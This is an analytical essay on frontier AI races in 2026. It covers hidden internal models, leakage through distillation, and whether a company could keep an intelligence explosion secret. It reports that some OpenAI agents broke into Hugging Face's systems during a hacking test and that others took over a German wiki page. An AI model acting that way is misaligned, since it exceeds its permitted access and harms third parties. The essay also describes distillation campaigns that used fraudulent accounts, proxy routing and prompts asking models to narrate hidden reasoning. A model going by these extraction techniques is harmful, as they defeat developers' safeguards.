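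The best Chinese developer is probably about half a year behind the best American one, and the gap has shown no clear trend since 2024. That lead is long enough to matter in a fast intelligence explosion, but China is still in the race.

### Models outside the rankings

CAISI's July report gives an idea of how much stronger a restricted model can be than those on general sale. Anthropic's restricted-access Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of building software exploits, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, which the company put on general sale at the end of May.

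The public gap is wrong only if companies hold their models back for different lengths of time:

true lead = public lead + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose a follower releases a model that matches the leader's public model two months after the leader released it. If the leader had used its model internally for four months before release, and the follower had used its own for one, the true lead is five months. If both hold their models back equally long, the true lead is two months, the same as the public lead.

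A company also benefits from having a model before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, as saying that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage" in that period. His team had brought some of its plans forward by six months. A manager's impression of product work is poor evidence about research speed, but the head start he describes is the kind a self-improving company would need to build the first superintelligence.

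By 8 September, within days of Astra's release, OpenAI had a model that it called "significantly more capable". Running as about 10,000 agents at once, that model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. People disputed how OpenAI reached the solution and who deserved the credit. The example matters for measuring leads because the best model in the September rankings was already a generation behind what OpenAI was using.

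### Near-ties in mathematics

Famous open problems provide an indirect test of these hidden models, because developers cannot have trained a model on the answer to an unsolved problem, and the dates of the results are public. Two of the results from autumn 2026 were close to ties between OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of simple conditions, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic said that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

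The other near-tie was over proving VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem. It implies that no short series of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined much like the determinant of a matrix. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) says that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November.

If OpenAI's internal models had been a year ahead of Anthropic's, Claude probably would not have solved either problem that autumn. So the near-ties are fairly good evidence against a very large hidden lead. They are much weaker evidence against a lead of a few months, because the two companies did not choose their problems independently.

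Theoretical computer science has a limited number of famous problems, and once AI had solved a few, both companies had an obvious reason to try the rest. Suppose one company is six months ahead and both start on the same problem in October. The stronger model might need a week and the weaker one a month. Their results would come out about three weeks apart, a gap that would greatly understate the six-month lead.

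News that a result exists can also help a rival. A team that hears the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false knows to look for a fast algorithm instead of a proof that none exists. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the release. Claude found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, so the announcement can't have helped it, though rumours could have. OpenAI must have found its own version some time before 26 October, so the real gap between the discoveries could be larger or smaller than ten days.

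The shared release date of the VP ≠ VNP proofs is even less informative about the gap between the two companies, because a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish once it sees a rival publishing. Either company might have had its proof for weeks beforehand.

OpenAI also released several major results alone. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) covers its 6 October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are extremely hard to find. In November OpenAI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, which determines how fast the work grows as the matrices get bigger. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that result.

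Anthropic had at least one internal model, which found slightly faster methods for two standard problems. One of these problems is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the work in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026).

OpenAI's longer list suggests that it was somewhat ahead in mathematics. This fits the public tests, including Lee's breakdown of Epoch's index, in which GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. But a company may have been able to produce results that are missing from its list. Anthropic had little to gain from proving the Unique Games Conjecture a second time, and a company that runs 10,000 agents on a problem may simply have spent more on it than its rivals.

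Skill at mathematics may also transfer only partly to building AI. Software engineering is closer to the daily work of a frontier developer, and Lee's breakdown had Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in that field, with 167 points to 164.

### Compute, money and staff

If the leaders' models are this close, a larger gap would probably have to come from a difference in resources. Compute is the most likely source, since a company can't copy its rival's chips.

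More training compute does not reliably produce a better model. Epoch roughly estimates that training took 5.0 × 10^26 arithmetic operations for Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute but scored about three points lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of its compute, though eight months later.

Compute for experiments may matter more. If two companies had equally good staff and models but one had twice the compute, that company's software would at first improve about 32% faster, assuming that people do the research, the elasticity between researchers and compute is 1, and λ is 0.8. If AI did all the research, the extra compute would also double the number of researchers, and the company's software would improve about 74% faster.

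Over a year, the company with more compute would extend a three-month lead to about seven months if humans did the research, or to about a year if AIs did. These figures unrealistically assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Still, a compute advantage that matters only moderately today could become decisive once AI does most of the research.

Staff numbers should matter less for the same reason. OpenAI's agents already work far more hours than its staff, so the amount of research labour it has depends heavily on how much compute it can give them. A few people with unusually good research taste could still make a difference.

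Money matters mainly because it buys compute. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's account of the Stanford figures. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, although CAISI notes that it had doubled every year since 2022. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October would cost about $600,000 if it continued for a working year. Z.ai's entire 2025 revenue would pay for that much agent use by about 175 researchers.

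Differences among the three leaders are harder to judge. Google can pay for chips with profits from its search business, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and on selling their models. Some of that money comes from competitors. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, which helps Anthropic pay for compute while Meta tries to catch up.

A company can also get more out of the chips it has. OpenAI's models helped design its Jalapeño chip, and Codex with Astra has since written code for it. On selected parts of a model, this code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. If the gain applied to all of OpenAI's experiments, it would be like having at least 50% more chips, but it probably applies to much less than that.

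Google has designed its own AI chips for about a decade and has the most money of its own to buy more, so it seems the most likely of the three to build a large advantage in compute. But it came third in the November ranking, so any existing advantage has not yet given it the best public model.

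## How a lead leaks, and when it grows anyway

Even a company with far more compute than its rivals would teach them something with every model it released. Leakage is the flow of a leader's knowledge or model abilities to its rivals by any route. The forecast's third premise is that the leader gains ground faster than rivals regain it through leakage. The routes differ in how much they leak and how easily a developer can close them.

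### Papers, people and stolen secrets

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several other Chinese companies then released open models, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed ones. The American leaders disclose less about training than they used to, but they still read what others publish, so publication helps leaders as well as followers.

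Rivals also learn just from seeing that something works. Once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put their effort there, which Epoch AI calls the "four minute mile" effect. DeepSeek released R1 within months of OpenAI's o1, using about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train R1, roughly a tenth of a speculative estimate for o1. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

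Even a rival that understood the method fully on the day of release would still have to train its own model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need to do research.

Staff who change employers can bring knowledge that products don't reveal, such as which promising ideas failed. In the best-known recent case, Meta hired heavily in 2025 for its new Superintelligence Labs, including researchers from the leading companies, but it was still not among the three leaders in December 2026. Most movement probably favours the companies that pay best. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

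Employees can also steal. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer for taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A rival with stolen documents still has to build something from them. Stolen model weights would be far more valuable, because the thief would immediately have a working copy of the model. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers.

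### Learning from a product

Anyone who can use a model can study it. Google's Gemini used to show users its full chain of reasoning, and some prominent early research on reasoning models built on that text. Google soon hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model usually gains only part of the stronger model's ability, and small models gain much less. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

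Open-weight releases give away the whole model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was, according to scaling01, by far the largest open-weight model when it was announced. Other developers can also train their own models on an open model's outputs. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. If Moonshot had learned from Claude and GPT, as American officials allege, some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work reached an American rival through China.

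### The American accusations and the Chinese reply

American companies have complained about distillation since R1 came out, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning that its models normally keep hidden. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) more specifically accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

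On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six Chinese AI companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* goes through the allegations against each.

| Company | What the agencies allege | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Since late 2024 |
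| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT for its Kimi models | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Copying reasoning and coding abilities | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |
| MiniMax | Extracting reasoning and reinforcement-learning data, and trying to manipulate Claude Code | Not given |

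The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They also said DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had obtained this way. They thought the campaigns probably went ahead "with Chinese government awareness", but did not allege that Beijing directed them.

gHale (2026), in *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies*, reports that the advisory also describes how the companies spread their requests across cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when one stopped working. Some asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. The agencies advised American developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers.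 Any customer wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing it.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears.

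Thinking Machines' use of Kimi supports the ministry on the first point. But Moonshot offers its model openly, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to build competing models. The ministry's defence of the technique also does not address the allegations about fraudulent accounts and disguised traffic. Chinese officials had gone slightly further in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where US Commerce Department officials raised the issue. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

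### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

In the same November report, a US official said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early experiment, far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic described, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models.

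Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained between 150 and 400 billion tokens from Claude, with most going to MiniMax. The open model Olmo 3, by comparison, used a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. These figures cover only the traffic that Anthropic found, so the true totals are probably higher.

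Reinforcement learning limits how much a follower can gain from a rival's answers. A model has to learn from its own attempts at a task, so a developer can't replace them with a rival's answers, and producing those attempts uses most of the compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that outputs from frontier models are a very good way to start training a reasoning model, but are far from the main reason for Chinese progress.

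Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Chinese labs face a gap of about tenfold, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Measured in doublings, a threefold saving would cover about half of that gap. On these rough numbers, distillation could be the largest single factor even if Chinese engineers' own work accounts for a great deal, so both sides of the Reuters dispute may be partly right.

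The official's claim also assumes that the gap has narrowed, but measured in months it has shown no clear trend since 2024, and Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said it may be widening. A developer with a tenth of the compute ought to fall further behind every year, and distillation may be part of the reason that hasn't happened.

The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time as American companies get better at stopping distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* predicts instead that losing access would not slow Chinese developers much. If American companies blocked most distillation and the Chinese lag stayed at about half a year through the next two generations of models, Kratsios would look wrong.

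### What a developer could shut off

A leader that stopped releasing its newest models would close some of these routes and leave others open.

| Route | What a rival can get | If the leader stops releasing models |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods and results | Open until the leader also stops publishing |
| Staff who leave | Methods, failed ideas, research judgement | Stays open |
| Studying the product | Clues about how the model works | Closes for new models |
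| Distillation | Some of the model's skills | Closes for new models |
| Espionage | Code, plans or the model itself | Stays open |
| Open weights | The whole model | Closes for new models |
| Knowing that something is possible | A direction for research | Closes only if the leader also hides its results |

Rivals would keep the answers they had already collected and could still learn from the leader's older models. They can also learn from the leader's announcements. When OpenAI published its work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, its rivals had no access to the model behind it, but they learned roughly how many agents OpenAI had run at once and what those agents could do.

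Withholding models also costs money. Lambert doesn't expect any leading laboratory to stop selling access to its models soon. A company that did would have to rely on investors or a parent company while its rivals used their revenue to buy chips. It might manage this for a year or two. Offering the strongest model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, is cheaper than withholding it entirely and still leaves fewer accounts to watch.

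For the forecast that a company will build the first superintelligence, the most important leaks are those among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Distillation probably matters less among them than it does for Chinese developers, because each already has a model about as good as the others' and can use it to generate training data. Departing staff and knowledge of what works probably matter more, and neither depends much on whether the leader sells its newest model.

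### A simple model of the gap

Let L be the leader's level of ability and F the follower's. Both improve at the same rate c through their own research, and the follower also picks up a share k of the gap in each period through leakage:

dL/dt = cL

dF/dt = cF + k(L − F)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap:

d(L − F)/dt = (c − k)(L − F)

The capability gap therefore grows if c is greater than k and shrinks if c is smaller. The relative gap, which is the gap as a share of the leader's level, always shrinks at rate k, however fast both sides improve.

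Suppose leaks close half the relative gap every eight months and the leader starts four months ahead. The table shows what happens over eight months, with the follower's starting level set at 1.

| Levels double every | Leader's level | Follower's level | Capability gap | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.00 to 8.00 | 1.00 to 6.00 | 1.00 to 2.00 | 4.0 to 1.7 months |
| 12 months | 1.26 to 2.00 | 1.00 to 1.79 | 0.26 to 0.21 | 4.0 to 1.9 months |

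In the fast case, the leader doubles twice, from 2 to 8. The gap falls from half of the leader's level to a quarter of it, but in absolute terms it doubles from 1 to 2. The follower is now at 6, a level the leader passed only about 1.7 months earlier. One analyst could truthfully say that the calendar lead between these two companies is shrinking, and another that the capability gap is growing. In the slow case, the calendar lead falls by nearly as much, but the capability gap also shrinks, by about a fifth.

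Each calendar lead in the table is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. A follower that keeps learning from the leader needs slightly less time than that to reach the leader's present level. In the fast case, it would get from 6 to 8 in about 1.4 months.

The model leaves out a lot. Real leaks come in bursts, such as a major release or a theft, and rivals need time to use them. Leaders also learn from followers. Ability has no natural unit, so a "doubling" depends partly on the scale one chooses. Most importantly, the model gives both sides the same c, although a self-improving company is supposed to do research faster than its rivals.

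Suppose instead that the leader's level doubles every four months and that the follower's would double every six months without leakage. The calendar lead would grow by four months every year without leakage, but with leakage it approaches a fixed length. The follower settles at k/(k + d) of the leader's level, where d is the difference between the two growth rates. If leakage alone would close half the relative gap in eight months, the follower settles at 60% of the leader's level, about 2.9 months behind. If closing half the gap would take 24 months, the follower settles at a third of the leader's level, about 6.3 months behind.

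So as long as some leakage continues, a steady research advantage lengthens the leader's lead but does not keep it growing. The calendar lead can keep growing only if the leader's speed advantage also keeps growing or the leaks nearly stop. This makes the third premise harder to satisfy, since being faster than everyone else is not enough.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model of a leading and a following country, in which AI also speeds up each side's research. It assumes, based on a published scenario, that the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped completely. These assumptions imply that the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month through leakage, which supplies about 81% of its progress at the start. Catching up takes longer than the original six months because the follower has less to copy as the gap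 closes and must cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

A follower that depends on copying can therefore come very close to the leader without passing it. In Gan's example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, and the leader could cut capability research from 50% of its compute to under 1% and stay ahead. A rival with strong research of its own is much more dangerous, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each face two such rivals.

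### How growth and leakage have changed

The growth rate c has probably risen, judging by METR's work at Anthropic. Nobody has measured k directly, but a second company now matches the best model much sooner than one matched GPT-4.

Something like the fast case in the table may already have happened. OpenAI's o1 held its lead for 98 days in early 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro held its for 84 days in 2026. If progress became 1.4 times as fast in between, which is METR's figure for all developers together, those 84 days contained as much progress as about 118 days at the old pace. The capability gap would then have grown even though the lead was shorter in days, but both changes are small enough to be noise.

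The Chinese lag has stayed at around half a year or more, which is harder to fit to the simplest version of the model. If both countries' developers did research at the same speed and half the relative gap leaked away every eight months, a six-month lag would shrink to less than a month within two years. Either leakage is slower than in the illustration or American companies do research faster than Chinese developers. The second explanation is likely, since the American companies have much more compute.

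Rivals may also be catching up for reasons other than leakage. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' new models with their previous ones and with the best rival model in each skill. Developers improved most in the skills where they were behind. But after accounting for the quality of a developer's own previous model, the study found no evidence that a stronger rival predicted a stronger new model. If followers were mainly copying, a stronger rival model should have helped them. The pattern fits diminishing returns, in which early gains in any skill come more easily than later ones. The data are observational, so they can't rule out leakage, but they are a reason to doubt that blocking it would keep followers from catching up.

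Developers and governments are trying to reduce k by hiding reasoning, banning suspicious accounts and disclosing less. Distillers are also trying harder. Just Security cites Google's threat researchers, who saw more attempts to extract Gemini's abilities over the year before their report. It is not clear which side is winning.

Export controls instead target the follower's own growth. On 16 November 2026 the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, partly because American companies are building enormous data centres. It also expects automated research to favour companies with more compute. Chinese developers could offset some of their disadvantage by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

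Automated research would change c more than anything else, and leakage might not keep up. People still take months to change jobs, and a training run may still take three months. If the leader's level doubled every month, then even if a rival learned the leader's methods immediately, the leader would be eight times as capable by the time the rival's model was ready. AI could help rivals understand and use leaked code faster, which would recover some of that time. Stealing the weights would recover nearly all of it, because a thief with enough chips could start running the leader's model within days.

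## How much a company can keep secret

In a fast intelligence explosion, theft could wipe out a company's lead within days, so the company would have a strong reason to reveal as little as possible. It could hide that a model exists, how capable the model is, how the company made it, and how much it speeds up the company's own research.

If a company hides how it made a model, the model is harder to copy, which protects the company's lead, but everyone can still see that it has one. Rivals and governments are more likely to react to news that a model is far more capable than any before it, or that it has made research many times faster. In the forecast, the work stays hidden until nobody can respond in time, so the forecast depends mainly on the company hiding capability and research speed.

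| What a company might hide | What the leading developers do in 2026 |
|---|---|
| That a model exists | Announce it within weeks or a few months, sometimes before outsiders can use it |
| How capable it is | Publish many test results at release or shortly before |
| How they made it | Keep most of this secret |
| How much it speeds up their research | Publish some figures and withhold most of the evidence |

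Companies often want people to know about their unreleased models. On 1 September, before customers could use Astra, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A week later, OpenAI credited "one of our internal models" with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

Companies say much less about training. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, and that other models helped supervise it. A rival could estimate the cost of such a run from these details, but not learn how to repeat it.

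Companies reveal research speed-ups selectively. Anthropic has reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about its overall pace. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In October, the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a report on how companies are trying to build self-improving AI as "a rare look" at that work.

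A fairly large number of people can read even the withheld material. Anthropic let its technical employees read the redacted parts of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, and planned to show them to some outside reviewers, who could object to the redactions. Restricting access in this way protects the details from rivals, but it would not work well for hiding an intelligence explosion.

### Why keep a model inside

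In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research argued that the most advanced systems will always appear first inside the companies that develop them. AI researchers are those companies' scarcest and most valuable workers, so automating their work is an obvious use for a new model, and doing so would help the leading company most. Stix and colleagues expected companies to release less as this advantage grew, and thought some models might never be used outside the company.

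Kwon and Casper add that a model can be more useful inside the company than outside it. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and restrict them with filters and usage limits, but their own staff often use "helpful-only" versions that try to comply with any request. Customers also want a stable product, whereas a company can change an internal model every day.

Compute is another reason to hold a model back, because a chip answering customers' questions can't also run a research agent. One former frontier researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If so, a company would lose a lot by renting out the same compute for $200,000.

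Over a longer period, however, a company that sells $100,000 of computing for $200,000 can pay for what it used and buy as much again, so sales this year mean more chips for research next year. But during a burst of progress lasting a few months, new chips would arrive too late to help. A company that expected such a burst would have a reason to stop serving customers just as its models became most powerful.

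### What researchers expect

The estimate of what $100,000 of compute is worth comes from interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger carried out in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, mostly PhD students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

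In the study's interviews about whether AI would automate AI research, 20 of the 25 participants gave a clear answer about how companies would deploy models capable of such research. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company. Seventeen of the 25 made the weaker prediction that systems with advanced coding or research abilities would increasingly be reserved for companies' or governments' own use.

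These were the most common reasons:

| Reason | Favours | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Public release would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Compute is limited | Internal use | 10 |
| Others might copy or misuse the model | Internal use | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
| Governments would step in | Release | 7 |

The sample is small, and people who agree to discuss an intelligence explosion for an hour are probably more worried about one than most researchers. The authors also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Still, some participants had seen from the inside how frontier companies decide what to release.

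Events since then partly contradict the half who expected internal use. The interviewers defined a research-capable system as one able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Astra meets that definition, and OpenAI sells it. However, some participants may have had much stronger systems in mind, and OpenAI did keep Astra to itself for a while. The mixed answers so far look closest to what has happened. One participant predicted that a company would keep its largest model for internal use and sell cheaper models distilled from it, which would bring in revenue without giving rivals access to the original.

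Participants generally used "internal deployment" to mean that the public and customers would not get the model. Governments might still know about it. So even the ten people who expected internal use were not necessarily predicting the kind of secrecy the forecast depends on.

### From first use to release

Public dates make it possible to estimate how long some developers had a model to themselves.

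| Model | The company had it | Outsiders learned what it could do | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before release | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None, only selected customers |
| GPT-6 Astra | In training experiments by 20 July 2026 | By 1 September 2026 | Within days of its 3 September launch |

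OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development of GPT-4 before releasing it. The interval for Mythos Preview was 42 days, based on dates in *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page that summarises Anthropic's published account of the model.

It is less certain how long OpenAI's staff had Astra before its launch. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Astra* that they had the model "weeks before launch". Its compute records include experiments on Astra-class models from 20 July, 45 days before the launch, but training a model doesn't mean staff were already using it for work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guessed from a jump in OpenAI researchers' spending on AI that they got Astra in late July. If he is right, they had it for five or six weeks before launch.

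Safety work can lengthen this private period. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against hacking. It also restricted its own researchers' use of the model from 7 August, so the company did not get unlimited extra use from the delay. OpenAI has since required new models of this kind to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them.

These intervals are close to the eight weeks that Metaculus forecasters expected to pass between the first AGI coming online and the public learning of it. If research runs at twice its normal speed, a company gains little in six weeks, because it does only twelve weeks' worth of work. If full automation made software research 16 times as fast, as in the earlier example, the company would make almost two years of software progress at the old pace in those six weeks. It might then get far ahead in secret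 without planning to, just by preparing its releases as carefully as it does now.

### What companies gained from going first

The strongest public statement about the value of early access is Thibault Sottiaux's remark, posted on X on 5 September, that Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. Sottiaux added in the same post, which Liberty reproduces in full, that productivity had "jumped so much" that OpenAI would launch some products planned for mid-2027 at its next developer conference, DevDay.

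OpenAI's own examples are more modest, and neither is a new idea for training a better model. Staff used Astra and Codex to turn three hours of footage from several cameras into a promotional video. Engineers used Astra to find the cause of slow Codex sessions in a test environment. Their fix, which is useful for a company that runs thousands of agents, made each response about 25 times faster while using about 30% more memory at peak.

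Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview is a good reason for caution about early impressions. In the first weeks of internal use, staff reported several cases where the model seemed to have made a major research contribution by itself. The company investigated and concluded that the claims did not hold up. It also credited people with the research advances behind Mythos Preview, because the models available during its development had given them little help.

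Astra was a stronger model, and OpenAI's agents were doing much more work by then, so Sottiaux may well have been right that his team sped up a lot. But he posted the claim two days after his company launched a product it wanted to sell. Private access has probably saved companies weeks or a few months of product development, and nobody outside them knows how much it has helped their research.

### How an intelligence explosion could stay secret

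Some people think a company could go through an entire intelligence explosion before outsiders realised it had begun. They argue that once its best models are worth more as researchers than as products, the company has less reason to show them to customers. News of its success might make rivals try harder, encourage foreign spies, or lead its own government to slow the project down or take it over. A government that saw superintelligence as a military advantage might also ask for secrecy.

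If AI did most of the research at a frontier developer, few of its thousands of employees would need to know how well the research was going. A small group of people could direct a very large AI workforce, and the company could monitor that workforce far more closely than it can monitor people. AI workers also don't change employers or meet journalists. This weakens the usual objection that a company with thousands of employees couldn't keep such a big secret.

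A simple calculation shows why the size of the group matters so much. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any month, independently of the others. If n people know it for m months, the chance that nobody reveals it is:

0.999^(n × m)

| People who know | Nobody reveals it in 3 months | Nobody reveals it in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | 55% |
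| 500 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | Almost zero |

The rate is invented, and real leaks are not independent, because people talk to one another and one public disclosure may encourage more. A leak would also be more likely if employees came to believe the company was doing something dangerous. Even so, the calculation supports the basic argument, since a secret with almost no chance of lasting becomes fairly safe when the group is cut from 2,000 people to 50 and the duration from a year to three months.

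The weak part of the argument is the assumption that AI workers are discreet. OpenAI's agents have already drawn attention to work the company was doing in private. During a test of hacking ability, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later had to explain the incident publicly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

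An AI workforce therefore removes some sources of leaks but adds others. Agents that didn't need internet access would be less likely to expose a project, and OpenAI has since isolated its models more strictly for safety reasons. But a company would rely on thousands of agents never to do anything outsiders might notice, at a time when it understood its newest models least.

### Money, staff and buildings

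A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because the leading companies need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and show investors growing revenue. Investors have become more important since then, and a company that hides its most impressive model gives up its best argument for a high valuation. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were planning stock market listings at combined valuations of more than $3.6 trillion. OpenAI was building a "super app" partly to persuade investors that it was more than a chatbot company.

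A company keeping its progress secret could raise money by telling a few large investors privately, but then more people would know. It could also fund itself by selling its older models. That would probably work for several months, until competitors had something better and customers began to leave. Government money could replace private investment, but the government would have to know what it was paying for, so the company could no longer keep the secret from it.

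Hiring is a smaller obstacle to secrecy. Good researchers want to work where the best models are, and a company can't attract them with a model it keeps secret. This matters less as AI takes over more of the research. But if a company suddenly stopped hiring, or moved many of its researchers to other work, its employees and rivals would have a strong hint that this had happened.

Employees who knew what the company was hiding might go to the press or the authorities. Outsiders might not believe them at first, because people in the AI industry often make dramatic claims. A claim that an internal model had made research ten times faster would sound much like ordinary publicity. A whistleblower with documents would be far more convincing, and so would several people who independently told the same story.

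No company could hide its data centres. A site for 100,000 chips is visible from the air, and suppliers, builders and power companies all know about it. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, since the building looks about the same whether they are serving customers or running research agents. Most of the construction would also happen before the intelligence explosion, when every large developer was building similar sites, so the data centres would show which companies could start one but not whether any had.

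That list is short, which makes a government's job easier. It would need to watch perhaps three companies closely, rather than a whole industry.

A company that hid a model would also lose customers' feedback. Outside users try things that staff never think of, and their corrections can improve the next version. The loss would be serious for a product such as an office assistant but small for a model that does AI research, because the users whose feedback matters most are the company's own researchers.

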